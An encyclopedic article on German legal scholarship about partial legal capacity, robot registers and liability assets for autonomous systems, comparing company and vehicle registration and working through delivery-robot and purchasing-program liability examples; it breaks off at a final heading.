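# Robot registers and partial legal capacity for robots in German legal scholarship

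## What do legal capacity and registration mean in German law?

Partial legal capacity for robots is a proposal in German private law to let autonomous systems hold certain rights and owe certain duties in their own name. An autonomous system here is a robot or program whose behaviour its maker and user cannot fully foresee because it learns or decides for itself. Scholars writing in German have argued for versions of the proposal since the 2000s. Some want an electronic person (elektronische Person, ePerson), a third kind of legal person beside human beings and organisations. Others want only partial legal capacity (Teilrechtsfähigkeit), limited to what the machine's function requires. A few add a public robot register (Roboterregister), which Susanne Beck among others has proposed, and liability assets (Haftungsmasse), which are money or property set aside to pay claims. Supporters hope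 to cover cases in which nobody is liable for what a machine does. Critics doubt that such cases are common or that a machine would have enough assets to be worth suing, and some fear for the special position of human beings in law. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, favour an electronic person with partial legal capacity but report both sides of the dispute. According to Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017 but saw no need for them in 2020.

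### Who can hold rights under the BGB

Legal capacity (Rechtsfähigkeit) is the ability to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. A holder can own a house, owe rent, inherit and be a party to a lawsuit. The German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) recognises three groups of holders.

Human beings, or natural persons, have legal capacity from the completion of birth (section 1), regardless of age or mental ability. The second group consists of juristic persons, which are organisations with a legal personality separate from that of their members, such as the registered association, the stock corporation (AG) and the limited liability company (GmbH). A foundation is also a juristic person, although it has no members. It is created when a founder dedicates assets to a purpose and a state authority recognises the foundation. The third group is the partnership with legal capacity,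 which section 14(2) defines as a partnership able to acquire rights and incur liabilities. According to Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, the legislature added this definition only in June 2000. German lawyers traditionally distinguish such partnerships from juristic persons because they regard the partnership as the partners bound together, not as a separate body.

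A robot belongs to none of these groups. *Rechts- und Geschäftsfähigkeit* (2018), a set of BGB extracts for schools, includes section 90, under which only physical objects are things. A robot is therefore a thing that somebody owns, and a program without a body is not a thing under that definition. The code has not classed animals as things since 1990, but they still have no legal capacity.

Legal capacity also differs from the capacity to contract (Geschäftsfähigkeit), which is the ability to bring about legal effects by one's own declarations. A newborn can own a block of flats but cannot sell it; the parents have to act for the child. Forster and Rieder point out that Roman law could separate the two capacities completely, whereas under the BGB someone who cannot hold rights and duties cannot conclude effective transactions either. A robot would therefore need at least some legal capacity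 before it could make contracts on its own account.

### Partial legal capacity in its accepted forms

Partial legal capacity is legal capacity limited to the rights and duties that an entity's function requires. The BGB contains no general definition of it. The idea comes from individual cases, which courts and scholars later grouped under one name. Gruber concludes from these cases that there is "not just one, but many" legal capacities, each with its own scope.

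The oldest case concerns the unborn child. Suppose a man dies in March and his daughter is born in June. Only a person alive at the time of death can inherit, and under section 1 the daughter had no legal capacity in March. Section 1923(2) therefore treats a child already conceived as if she had been born before the death, so she inherits if she is later born alive. Gruber also counts the protection of the unborn against injury under section 823(1), the BGB's general rule on liability for fault, as an example. The child gets these rights early because she would otherwise lose them, and they don't give her other capacities, such as the ability to hold an office or marry.

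The founders of a GmbH must have their articles notarised and then wait for the court to enter the company in the commercial register, as Fest (2021) sets out in *Eigene Rechtspersönlichkeit*. The GmbH as such does not exist during that wait, but the founders need somewhere to pay their contributions, and perhaps a lease. The courts therefore let the company in formation (Vorgesellschaft) hold rights and incur debts, which the GmbH takes over on entry. Jan-Erik Schirmer has used this intermediate stage as a model for robots.

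The civil-law partnership (Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts, GbR) is the basic form for people who pursue a common purpose by contract. In the leading case, decided on 29 January 2001, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, held that such a partnership has legal capacity in so far as it creates its own rights and duties by taking part in legal dealings, but that this does not make it a juristic person (BGHZ 146, 341, reprinted by HVBG in *Zur Haftung einer Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts*, 2001). The case concerned an unpaid bill of exchange, and the defendants included a building consortium organised as a civil-law partnership. The appeal court had dismissed the claim against the consortium because it considered that such a partnership could not be a party to a lawsuit. The Federal Court of Justice reversed that ruling and added that the same already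 applied to companies in formation.

The court's reasons were largely practical. If only the partners held the rights, every long-term contract would need renewal or confirmation whenever a partner left or joined. Insolvency law already treated the partnership as the holder of its own insolvent estate. The court also found that the BGB's drafters had deliberately left the theory of the partnership open, so it saw room to decide by practical need. An English note, *Federal Court of Justice (BGH) hands down landmark judgment* (2001), called the ruling "a radical novelty".

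Four years later, in its decision of 2 June 2005 (BGHZ 163, 154), the same court recognised the legal capacity of the condominium association, the community of flat owners in one building. According to Bub's summary for the Bundestag, the association has this capacity so far as it takes part in legal dealings when managing the common property. It can order heating oil and owe the price, for example, but this does not make it the owner of the individual flats. The Bavarian notaries' journal MittBayNot (2005) printed the decision under the heading "Teilrechtsfähigkeit", the term now also used in the debate about robots.

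The word "partial" now fits both groups less well than it did. The present BGB allows a partnership that is meant to take part in legal dealings to acquire rights and incur liabilities, without the court's qualification "in so far as". Section 9a of the Condominium Act gives the owners' association the same capacity and adds that it can sue and be sued. In both cases, judges first recognised a limited capacity and the legislature later generalised it. However, all of these entities either are human beings at an early stage or depend on people who already had legal capacity and could make contracts, contribute assets and act for the group.

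### What an entry in a register does

The commercial register (Handelsregister) is an electronic public register kept by the courts, where anyone can look up a company's name, its seat and the people entitled to represent it. German lawyers distinguish between constitutive entries, which bring about a legal result, and declaratory entries, which publish a result that has come about independently of the entry.

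Registration is constitutive for a GmbH, meaning that it becomes a juristic person only when it is entered in the register. Until then it is at most a company in formation. A non-commercial association likewise obtains legal capacity through entry in the register of associations (section 21). The founders of a GmbH must also provide share capital, normally at least 25,000 euros, of which at least half must be available before they apply for registration. After registration, creditors can as a rule look only to the company's own assets for payment.

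By contrast, a sole trader who runs a commercial business is a merchant because of that business, registered or not. The trader must still register, and the court can enforce this duty with penalties of up to 5,000 euros (Fest 2026, *Gesellschaftsrecht im Überblick*). Similarly, the dismissal of a GmbH's managing director takes effect at once, and the register entry only announces it.

Declaratory entries still have legal effects, because section 15 of the Commercial Code protects people who rely on the register. If a GmbH dismisses its director and does not have this entered in the register, a supplier who does not know of the dismissal can hold the company to a contract that the former director signs in its name. Registration therefore determines who bears the risk of outdated information, even where it does not create a legal person.

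The civil-law partnership is the clearest example of legal capacity without registration. It has had its own register, the Gesellschaftsregister, since 1 January 2024. The reform began with a government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Personengesellschaftsrechts* (2021), whose explanatory text states that registration should be voluntary and not a condition of legal capacity. Under section 705(2), the partnership can acquire rights and incur liabilities if the partners jointly intend it to take part in legal dealings, but not if it merely orders the partners' relations among themselves. Under section 719(1), it comes into existence towards outsiders as soon as it takes part in legal dealings with the consent of all partners, and at the latest when the court enters it in the register.

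The words "at the latest" mean that registration is sufficient but not necessary for legal capacity. A partnership that has been trading for years already has legal capacity before it is entered in the register, but one that registers before doing any business comes into existence towards outsiders through the entry. *Die eingetragene Gesellschaft bürgerlichen Rechts mit Auslandsbezug*, an April 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the law in the same terms. It says that application is voluntary and that the register's purpose is to make the partnership's identity, its partners and their power to represent it visible to the public.

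Staying out of the register still limits what a partnership can do. Fest gives the example of an unregistered partnership that wants to buy land. It has the legal capacity to own the land, but a buyer becomes owner only on entry in the land register, and the land registry must refuse to enter a partnership that is not in the partnership register. If the partnership inherits the land, it becomes owner immediately by operation of law, but it cannot have the land register corrected in its favour until it registers. Fest calls this a difference between substantive and formal capacity. According to him, the legislature did not impose a general duty to register because the fees would be disproportionate for a partnership formed for a single occasion. Instead, it required registration where outsiders most need certainty, above all in dealings with land and in holding shares in other companies.

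### Motor vehicles: a register without a legal person

The vehicle register records things, and an entry does not make the vehicle itself capable of owing anything. Local registration offices and the Federal Motor Transport Authority store each vehicle's identification number and number plate, along with the details of its keeper (Halter), the person who uses the vehicle for his or her own account and controls that use. The keeper is often the owner, but the keeper of a leased car is usually the customer. The register is less open than the commercial register. Someone who has been in an accident can obtain the keeper's name and address to pursue a claim, but there is no general right to browse the register.

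The entry is valuable to an injured person because section 7 of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to compensate for death, injury or damage to property that occurs in the operation of the vehicle. This keeper liability (Halterhaftung) requires no fault, so a keeper whose brakes fail without warning is liable even if the garage checked them the day before. The main defence is force majeure, and a person who takes the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is generally liable instead of the keeper. Because the liability is strict, the Act caps compensation, ordinarily at five million euros for deaths and injuries from one event.

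The third element is compulsory insurance. The keeper must take out liability insurance that also covers the owner and the driver, and the registration office will not register an ordinary car without proof of it. An injured person can claim directly against the insurer. The insurer generally has to pay up to the statutory minimum sums even when it could refuse cover to the keeper, for instance because of an unpaid premium, and it can then try to recover the money from the keeper.

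Vehicles thus have a register and a reliable source of payment, but no legal capacity. A GmbH acquires all three together, which may be why writers on robots so readily treat them as one package. A source of payment still requires someone who owes the money. The Federal Court of Justice stated in 2001 that only a legal subject can owe a debt, not a mass of assets. For cars, those subjects are the keeper and the insurer.

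| | Start of legal capacity | Role of the register | Who or what pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GmbH | Entry in the commercial register | Creates the legal person and publishes its details | As a rule only the company's assets |
| Civil-law partnership | Participation in legal dealings with all partners' consent, at the latest entry | Mainly publishes; voluntary | The partnership's assets and every partner personally, without limit |
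| Condominium association | Opening of the separate land registers for the flats | Records the flats; the association arises by statute at the same moment | The association's assets and the owners in proportion to their shares |
| Motor vehicle | None | Identifies the vehicle and its keeper | The keeper and the keeper's insurer |

### The two problems behind the proposals

The debate about robots started from two kinds of case. The first is a declaration of intent (Willenserklärung) that no human being formed. Forster and Rieder use the example of high-frequency trading, where an algorithm determines when to place an order and for what quantity. Such a program might buy a block of shares that its operator had never considered and would have refused. German contract law rests on declarations of intent, which must be traceable to some human conduct. According to Forster and Rieder, it becomes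 doubtful whether switching the program on is enough when its degree of autonomy is very high, so ordinary automated ordering does not raise the problem in the same form.

The second is damage without provable human fault. For example, a nursing home uses a transport robot that adapts its routes based on experience. The robot takes a corridor that is new to it and knocks down a visitor. The home had followed the instructions and supervised the robot properly, and no expert can identify a mistake by the maker. Section 823(1) requires intent or negligence, and the visitor can show neither. Keeper liability does not apply because the robot is not a motor vehicle. The courts also refuse to extend strict liability to new sources of danger by analogy, a position that Forster and Rieder trace to the Reichsgericht, the supreme court before 1945.

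Writers on the subject use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm or makes a declaration that existing law cannot attribute to any human or company. Complaints about such gaps often include problems that fall outside this definition. For example, the visitor may have a claim against the maker but be unable to prove which of several software components failed, or the maker may be liable but bankrupt. In both cases there is a responsible party under existing law, and the difficulty lies in proving the claim or collecting the money.

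## What would a robot register and liability assets do?

The visitor injured in the nursing home has nobody to claim compensation from. Liability assets would provide money for such a case, and the visitor could look up in a register where the money is held and who paid it in. There must also be a debtor, and some German scholars propose that this should be the robot.

### Beck's electronic person

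Susanne Beck, a criminal law scholar, combines a register, liability assets and limited legal capacity in one model. She outlines it in the slides of an undated talk, *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* ("Sense and nonsense of questions of status"), and in a 2013 book chapter with almost the same title.

In the talk, programmers, makers, sellers and users all pay into the liability assets. Beck adds that the robot might receive a "wage", so that part of the money would come from its own work. The electronic person takes part in legal dealings independently, and in those dealings it is liable in its own name and has rights to the same extent. A claimant who can prove that one of the participants made a mistake can still seek recourse against that participant. A register comparable to the commercial register carries specified details, which Beck does not list. She also gives no figure for the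 assets and leaves open whether the entry would be constitutive or declaratory.

Unlike full legal capacity, this model covers only a limited field. A delivery robot might need to own its assets, pay for charging and be liable for damage on its route. Forster and Rieder cite Beck's chapter for the odd questions that full capacity would raise, such as whether a robot could marry or inherit. They also cite it for the advantage that lawmakers can tailor a separate category to robots instead of stretching existing ones.

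Beck's electronic person adds a debtor, but recourse against people proven to be at fault remains, so a negligent programmer is still liable. The model changes the result mainly where nobody can prove a human mistake. In those cases, the injured person gains a claim worth as much as the robot's assets.

### Why Beck wants a status set by statute

Beck's talk is mostly about whether lawyers should ask about a robot's status at all. She lists the usual grounds for assigning a status: nature, analogy, intuition, religion or worldview, and a deliberate decision (Setzung), which may rest on efficiency. The possible statuses for a robot range from mere tool, through messenger or agent, to something like an animal, a juristic person or a human being.

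She prefers the deliberate decision because the other grounds work badly for machines. Human categories such as action, autonomy, the capacity to suffer and dignity do not carry over to them. Science fiction has distorted people's intuitions, and arguments from nature or religion are hard to apply to something that people built. The legislature should therefore define a separate status for machines. It should use more neutral concepts such as liability and attribution, and human ones such as guilt only where it cannot avoid them. In the nursing-home case, a court would then only have to apply the statute's rule on which damage is attributed to the robot, without deciding whether the robot "chose" the corridor in any human sense.

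Beck identifies several drawbacks of status debates. Participants give too much weight to naturalistic, historical and religious arguments, and they tend to consider only similarities or only differences. They can apply categories made for other entities to a new kind of entity, overlook what is peculiar to it, and carry over existing rules that fit it poorly, which may leave gaps. Such debates can also entrench outdated categories, and a status that contradicts moral intuitions may have little effect.

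The alternative would be separate rules for each problem, without any general status. Beck grants that such rules would be more precise, but she expects high complexity, many separate debates and no coherent overall scheme. She calls her own proposal a compromise. Her warning about analogies to institutions made for other purposes also applies to her comparison with the commercial register.

### Earlier proposals and the European Parliament

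The idea of a register that pays for damage by machines is older than the German debate. In 1996 the American lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing registry" in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*. Developers would submit a program for certification and pay a premium that rose with its risk. The registry would then pay for damage involving certified programs without inquiring into fault. The scheme resembled insurance and did not require the program to be a legal person.

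In *A Legal Analysis of Human and Electronic Agents* (2004), Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner proposed a register of agents and an electronic person with limited liability for software that concludes contracts. Hawighorst, in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), names them among the early supporters of a legal status for such systems.

Assets matter for contracts too. Under section 179 BGB, a person who contracts in another's name without authority can be personally liable. Forster and Rieder point out that if the law treated a robot as an agent and it exceeded its authority, this rule would not help the other party, because the robot has no assets to pay with.

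The idea reached European politics with the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules on robotics. Parliament favoured a Union-wide registration system for advanced robots, where relevant and necessary for specific categories. It wanted the European Commission to draw up the criteria and to examine whether an EU agency should run the register.

Paragraph 59 of the resolution lists solutions for the Commission to examine. One is compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance. Another is a compensation fund, either for all autonomous robots or for each category, with a single payment when a robot comes onto the market or regular payments during its life. Makers, programmers, owners and users who contribute might have limited liability in return. Each robot would have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the limits of the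 fund's liability for property damage and the names of the contributors. Only the last item concerns legal personality. Under it, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become electronic persons responsible for the damage they cause.

Parliament's final resolution was worded more cautiously than the earlier motion. The motion, as quoted in 2016 by ROSE, a Finnish research project on robots in welfare services, gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". The resolution mentions only responsibility for damage in this context. Later accounts often simplify it. *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, from bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, describes the resolution as a call to introduce the new legal category. Parliament asked the Commission to consider the category as one solution among several, and most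 of the others would work without it.

### The designs of Kleiner and Linardatos

Two books from 2021 develop the idea in far more detail. In one of them, *Die elektronische Person*, his doctoral thesis at Freiburg, Kleiner (2021) proposes a new kind of juristic person to which the law would attribute an autonomous system's declarations and actions. This differs slightly from the usual idea of a third category beside natural and juristic persons. Kleiner justifies the new person by the aim of making autonomous systems usable in legal dealings, and he limits it to that aim.

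Kleiner's design includes registration, and he treats application, entry and technical requirements as part of how an electronic person comes into being. He separately discusses whether the entry should be constitutive or declaratory, and liability for a system before its entry. The liability issue resembles that of the GmbH in formation, because the system may already be running and causing damage while the application is pending.

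For the liability assets, Kleiner considers a payment by the applicant, a pool that builds up with the system's success, and a contractual guarantee by a human being. He also examines compulsory insurance for dangerous electronic persons, a duty to top up the pool, and insurance in place of assets. His electronic person takes part in legal dealings, but another person can also hold a transferable right in it. This is similar to company law, where a GmbH owns property while other people own and sell shares in it.

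Linardatos (2021), in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, argues that if the hardware, software and data of a networked machine come from different suppliers, an injured person may not be able to show whose contribution caused the accident. He therefore wants a legal subject that channels responsibility and liability to one place, a "one-stop shop". He is not concerned with personhood in a philosophical or moral sense.

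Linardatos's design sets conditions for registration and combines two techniques for creating legal persons. In a concession system, a state authority grants legal personality. In a normative system, an organisation that meets the statutory conditions is entitled to be registered, as a GmbH is. Linardatos's conditions concern identification, purpose, publicity, organisation and liability assets. The assets may be equity, insurance or both, but entry must carry some cost. The book contains a draft statute with rules for both forms. Linardatos also holds that the electronic person must not be used to shield individuals from liability, a limit close to Beck's rule on recourse.

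Hawighorst's more recent book likewise treats a duty to register as a way to make the system identifiable, and deals with liability assets under a separate heading. The separation is useful because a claimant can learn from an entry which machine caused the damage and whom to approach, but the entry does not guarantee that there is any money to pay the claim.

### An invented example: the delivery robot

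Suppose a registered delivery robot has liability assets of 50,000 euros. It swerves on the pavement, breaks a shop window and ruins the stock behind it, causing 80,000 euros of damage. No human is at fault, and the robot has no defect that would make its maker liable. The three rules below are simplified.

Under Beck's model, the robot owes the shopkeeper 80,000 euros, and its assets cover 50,000. The shopkeeper cannot recover the remaining 30,000 from the programmer, maker, seller or user, because recourse depends on a proven mistake. That sum stays unpaid unless the robot earns more or somebody tops up its assets. If the operator can scrap the robot and register a new one, the shopkeeper will probably never get the rest.

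Several victims may also have to share the liability assets. If two shopkeepers had lost 60,000 and 20,000 euros, a proportional division of 50,000 euros in assets would give them 37,500 and 12,500 euros. Without such a rule, the shopkeeper with the larger claim could take everything by enforcing it first.

If the robot also has compulsory insurance that covers its liability up to at least 80,000 euros, with no excess, the insurer pays the shopkeeper in full and the assets are not used. If the policy covers only what the assets cannot pay, the shopkeeper still recovers the whole loss, with 50,000 euros coming from the assets and 30,000 from the insurer.

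Under a rule like keeper liability, the delivery company that runs the robot owes the 80,000 euros even though it did nothing wrong. The company is liable with everything it owns, and if the law also requires insurance, its insurer pays. The robot owes nothing, so it doesn't need legal capacity or assets.

| Rule | Who owes the 80,000 euros | Who pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck's model | The robot | The liability assets: 50,000 euros | 30,000 euros |
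| Beck's model with compulsory insurance | The robot | The insurer, alone or together with the assets: 80,000 euros | Nothing |
| A rule like keeper liability | The delivery company | The company or its insurer: 80,000 euros | Nothing, if the company is solvent or insured |

In this example, legal capacity gives the shopkeeper a defendant, but the insurance covers the remaining 30,000 euros. A larger pool would cover it too, but if every robot in a fleet of 1,000 needed 80,000 euros of its own, the operator would have to set aside 80 million euros, most of which would never be needed to pay for damage.

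### Company features and vehicle features

Beck compares her register with the commercial register, and much of her model follows company law. The electronic person acts in its own name, has assets separate from those of the people behind it and publishes details for those who deal with it. A supplier considering a contract with a robot would want the same information as a supplier of a GmbH, such as who may represent the robot and what assets are available to meet claims against it.

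The resemblance to a GmbH is weaker for the people who pay. The founders of a GmbH contribute capital because they want to run a business and share its profits. Beck's contributors include a seller who may have no further interest in the robot after selling it. Their contributions look more like insurance premiums or a levy. Unlike the creditors of a GmbH, claimants under Beck's model can also sue any participant whose mistake they can prove, in addition to claiming against the assets.

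For street accidents, a robot register needs features of the vehicle register. The shopkeeper did not choose to deal with the robot and could not have checked its finances beforehand. Afterwards, the shopkeeper needs a visible number, the name of the responsible company and an insurer. Parliament's list borrows from both models. The registration number and compulsory insurance resemble the rules for cars, while public information about the fund and its limits resembles company law.

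Unlike the vehicle features, some company features, such as owning assets and being a party to a contract, require legal capacity. A shared liability fund lies between the two, because the fund could be a juristic person, such as a foundation, and owe compensation under a statute while the robots remain things. Another option is to put the robot into a company. Forster and Rieder report Christiane Wendehorst's idea of an "E-GmbH" with a liability fund, which would avoid the dispute about robot personality, but they reject it as an artificial detour that adds company-law problems.

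### Objections to registers and funds

Martin Ebers, whom Forster and Rieder cite, objects that in some cases nobody can locate the artificial intelligence, and that a register of machines would not easily solve this. An authority can fix a number to the delivery robot's body. But a trading program may run on servers in several countries, change with every update and exist in a hundred copies, so it is not obvious whether a register should list the program, each copy or each version. A single program might also steer a whole fleet of robots. One entry per robot would then record the bodies but not the program that caused the mistake.

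Supporters can reply that the law may make identification a condition of entry, as Linardatos does. Kleiner considers whether an electronic person needs a mark of identification and separately discusses the copying of autonomous systems. Requiring identification keeps the register accurate, but it does not help someone who suffers damage from a system that cannot meet the requirement. The design therefore works best for physical robots with a known operator, but a rule like keeper liability would also be easy to apply to them.

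Ebers also doubts that a fund reliably protects injured people against insolvency. The 30,000 euros in the example show the problem for a single robot. Pooling helps because accidents rarely happen to all robots at once. A shared fund of five million euros could pay for 62 accidents of 80,000 euros each, while splitting the same sum among 1,000 robots would leave only 5,000 euros for each. But robots that run the same software can fail together, and one faulty update might empty the fund in a day. A duty to top up the fund moves the risk to the contributors, who may be insolvent themselves. Insurers can spread losses more widely, but only if they are willing to cover the risk. *Digitalisierung und Recht* (2018), a talk at the Technical University of Munich, lists insurability among the open questions.

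Other critics fear that companies would use robots' legal status to avoid liability. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that 156 AI specialists from 14 countries signed a joint letter against the European plans. One of them, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, warned that companies could "slime out of their responsibilities". This objection is stronger against Parliament's option of limited liability for contributors than against Beck's model, in which a participant at fault remains liable. But Beck's rule protects only claimants who can prove the participant's mistake. If legislators decided against strict liability for operators because robots could be liable themselves, the shopkeeper in the example would be 30,000 euros worse off.

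The hardest objection to answer is that insurance can pay victims without a new legal person, as it does for cars. The Munich talk calls wider strict liability "better" than an electronic person. bidt goes further, arguing that fundamental reservations about attributing responsibility to a machine would remain even if insurance compensated every victim. Linardatos replies that an electronic person could relieve claimants of difficult proof and combine contributions from many parties. This is an advantage when many suppliers contribute to one machine, but a statute could achieve the same by making the operator liable first and letting it recover shares from the others.

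The insurance argument is weaker for contracts. If a program buys goods its operator never wanted, the seller needs to know who must accept and pay for them, and a liability policy does not determine who the buyer is. An electronic person could be the buyer, but the seller would then depend on its assets for payment. The law could instead bind the operator to the program's declarations, which would give the seller a buyer without any entry in a robot register.

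## Does partial legal capacity depend on registration?

Kleiner and Linardatos treat registration as part of creating an electronic person. Scholars who argue only for partial legal capacity generally don't require a machine to be registered first. They would give it a few legal capacities because of the work it does for somebody else, above all concluding contracts. A requirement that the machine have assets is harder to drop than registration, because the machine can end up as the only debtor when a contract goes wrong.

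### The humanization trap and the servant

In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, a short summary of his position from August 2019, Schirmer accepts that responsibility gaps exist and that full legal personality for robots could solve many of the problems. He still rejects it, arguing that personality in Western legal systems is primarily a moral matter. In his view, morality demands that the law recognise human beings, and to some extent their associations, as persons, and full personality would put robots on the same legal level as human beings.

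He calls the result the "humanization trap". The law presumes that a person has general legal capacity and capacity for each specific right, so anyone who wants to withhold a right must give a reason. If a warehouse robot were a person, the legislature would have to explain why the rules on working hours do not protect it, or why it cannot invoke the constitution.

Partial legal capacity reverses this burden of justification. The robot starts with no rights, and anyone who wants to add one must show that the robot's function requires it. A robot that carries boxes, for example, does not need a right to rest breaks to do its work, so nobody has to justify the lack of one. Schirmer compares this method with the Bauhaus principle that form follows function.

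Schirmer then turns to the function of these machines, which he describes as "sophisticated servants" for now. A self-driving car transports its passenger, and a trading algorithm trades for the account of its user. Almost none of these machines pursue interests of their own. Because they decide for themselves but act for a master, they need the capacity to make declarations that bind the master, but not the capacity to inherit or own a house. Schirmer sees uses for partial legal capacity in contract formation and even in criminal law. He does not consider it urgent to protect machines from their masters.

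He insists only that the solution buys time while nobody knows where the technology will lead, not that it is the best one.

### An unregistered company as the model

Schirmer's precedent is the company in formation, which has partial legal capacity before it is registered but lacks any legal capability that requires registration. In the 2019 summary, he calls for neither a robot register nor assets held by the robot. Forster and Rieder cite his earlier article "Rechtsfähige Roboter?" (2016) for classifying a robot as an agent, someone who makes declarations on another's behalf.

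The comparison with a company in formation supports legal capacity without registration, but it leaves out the people behind the company. Under section 11(2) of the GmbH Act, anyone who acts in the company's name before registration is personally liable. The founders must also cover its losses. If the company has no money, a supplier may therefore still be able to get payment from these people. A company is also normally in formation for only weeks or months, whereas a robot would have partial legal capacity for as long as it operated.

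### A purchasing agent exceeds its authority

Suppose a furniture maker uses a program that selects suppliers and negotiates prices. The program may spend up to 20,000 euros on a single order. It forecasts a shortage of oak and orders timber for 60,000 euros from a sawmill, in the furniture maker's name. Prices then fall, and the furniture maker rejects the order. The sawmill resells the timber for 45,000 euros, which is 15,000 euros less than the order price.

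If the program has the limited capacity that Schirmer proposes, the BGB's rules on agency can apply to it. Under section 164(1), a declaration binds the principal directly if the agent makes it in the principal's name and within the agent's authority. Under section 165, the agent need not have full capacity to contract. A 16-year-old trainee can buy timber for an employer, for example, because the consequences fall on the employer. Agency is therefore an attractive model for machines. If the program had ordered oak for 18,000 euros as an agent, the furniture maker would have owed the full price.

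But the order exceeded the program's authority, so under section 177 the contract depends on the furniture maker's approval. The sawmill can demand a decision, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. While it waits, the sawmill may withdraw from the contract under section 178 unless it knew that the program lacked the authority. Once the furniture maker refuses, there is no contract between them.

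Under section 179, the sawmill's claim is now against the program as agent. An agent who cannot prove its authority owes performance or damages, whichever the other party chooses. The program would owe either 60,000 euros in return for the timber or 15,000 euros in damages. If an agent did not know that it lacked authority, it owes only the loss caused by relying on the contract under section 179(2), which might be 1,500 euros for loading and transport. A court would have to decide what the program "knew", perhaps by checking whether its settings contained the spending limit.

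The sawmill would have little chance of collecting any of these sums, because the program owns nothing. The sawmill may not even have a legal claim, since section 179(3) exempts agents with limited capacity to contract from liability unless they acted with the consent of their legal representative. The comparison with the trainee, which helps the program qualify as an agent, would also exempt it from liability.

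The furniture maker might still be bound if it had given the impression that the program had wider authority, for instance by paying for earlier oversized orders without objection. It might also owe compensation for carelessness if it used the program without a working limit. For either claim, the sawmill would have to prove facts about the furniture maker's conduct, and it may not be able to.

Partial legal capacity can even leave the seller worse off. The prevailing view in German private law, which Teubner (2019) describes and criticizes in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, treats the operator as the author of whatever the program declares. On that view, an internal spending limit would normally not affect the sawmill's claim. The furniture maker would owe 60,000 euros unless it could avoid the contract for mistake, and then it would generally have to compensate the sawmill for its reliance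 loss. If the law instead treats the program as an agent that exceeded its authority, the sawmill loses its claim against this solvent debtor.

If the program had 10,000 euros in its own account, it could pay two thirds of the sawmill's loss. Insurance could cover all of it, or a statute could make the furniture maker liable for excesses.

A register is less obviously useful here. If a register like Beck's also showed the spending limit, the sawmill could check the limit before accepting the order, which would prevent many disputes. However, section 179(3) also denies the claim to anyone who should have known that the authority was missing, so a sawmill that did not look up the limit might lose its claim against the program's assets.

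### Property only where the risk calls for it

Gruber approaches agency through people's liability for their technical equipment. His main case is the Federal Court of Justice's "Halzband" decision of 2009. A man had kept his eBay login data in a desk that his wife could also use, and she offered a necklace through his account with wording that referred to Cartier. The court treated him as if he had acted himself, because he had not secured the data. In Gruber's reading, the account had become a dependent part of its holder, who was now a legal subject extended by technology. The court limited this idea in 2011, when it refused to hold an account holder to a contract that someone else had concluded through the account without permission.

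Gruber thinks this kind of extension fails for autonomous software. An eBay account does nothing by itself, but a purchasing program may act against its user's plans, so program and user form only a loose and unstable unit. For such programs he would apply the agency rules in sections 164 and following. Most writers reject that step because an agent must have legal capacity and software has none. Gruber replies that the law can grant a program a single capacity, the ability to issue binding declarations for someone else.

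Unlike Schirmer in his summary, Gruber then considers how a program's liabilities would be covered. A program could also receive the ability to own property "if need be", so that recoverable assets exist before anyone uses it for risky transactions. The furniture maker would have to fund an account before letting the program place large orders. Gruber mentions compulsory insurance as another possibility and proposes no register. Adding the ability to own property fits Schirmer's method of adding rights one at a time, since the gap in section 179 provides a functional reason for it. It does not make the program a holder of fundamental rights. For Gruber, protection of dignity would require a being with a body and experiences of its own that people could recognise as a member of human society.

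### Three risks and three statuses

Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology in Frankfurt, divides the problem by type of risk. He considers a program autonomous when it decides under uncertainty. It must choose between alternatives and weigh several criteria, and its programmer must be unable to predict its behaviour or explain it afterwards, and able only to correct it later. A program that reorders 100 boards whenever stock falls to 20 does not meet this test, but one that forecasts an oak shortage and bargains over the price may well meet it. Teubner does not require consciousness, empathy or even independent learning.

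| Risk | Typical situation | Proposed status | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | One identifiable program makes its own decisions | Agent with partial legal capacity | The principal |
| Association | Human and machine contributions can no longer be separated | Member of a human-machine association | The association |
| Networking | Many programs interact and nobody can identify the decision-maker | Element of a risk pool | The pool and its compulsory members |

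The program in the first row needs no money, because its capacity serves to make somebody else liable. Under section 278 BGB, a debtor is liable for the fault of people it uses to perform a contract. If a human dispatcher at the furniture maker sends a customer the wrong table, the company is responsible for the dispatcher's mistake. If software makes the same mistake, the company is liable under the prevailing view only for its own breach, and it pays nothing if it can disprove one. Teubner considers this unequal treatment. He would recognise the software as a performance assistant, which in his view requires partial legal capacity, and hold the company liable for its errors.

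Teubner applies the same idea outside contracts. Many scholars want strict liability, which covers harm from the lawful use of a dangerous thing. Teubner objects that the danger here is a wrong decision, and that strict liability usually excludes purely financial losses. He would make the operator liable whenever the program's own conduct was unlawful. In the nursing-home case from the first section, the visitor would have a claim against the home, but not against the robot, if the robot's choice of movement fell below the required standard.

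This answers much of the question of assets, but it does not settle the oak order. There the program tried to make a contract that the principal had not authorised, rather than performing an existing one badly, and under the ordinary agency rules the sawmill's claim is still against the program.

The other two statuses raise the question of funds again. Teubner's *Digital Personhood?* describes a human-machine association that becomes the contracting party instead of the human principal. A seller would need to know whether the association owns anything or which people back it. For networks, the law would impose a risk pool, and anyone whose actions or programs entered its area would be liable as a compulsory member. Teubner wants lawmakers to draw the pool's boundaries to suit managing the risk collectively. He proposes no register for any of the three statuses, although claimants would find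 it hard to sue a pool without some record of its members.

### Would a penniless program care about liability?

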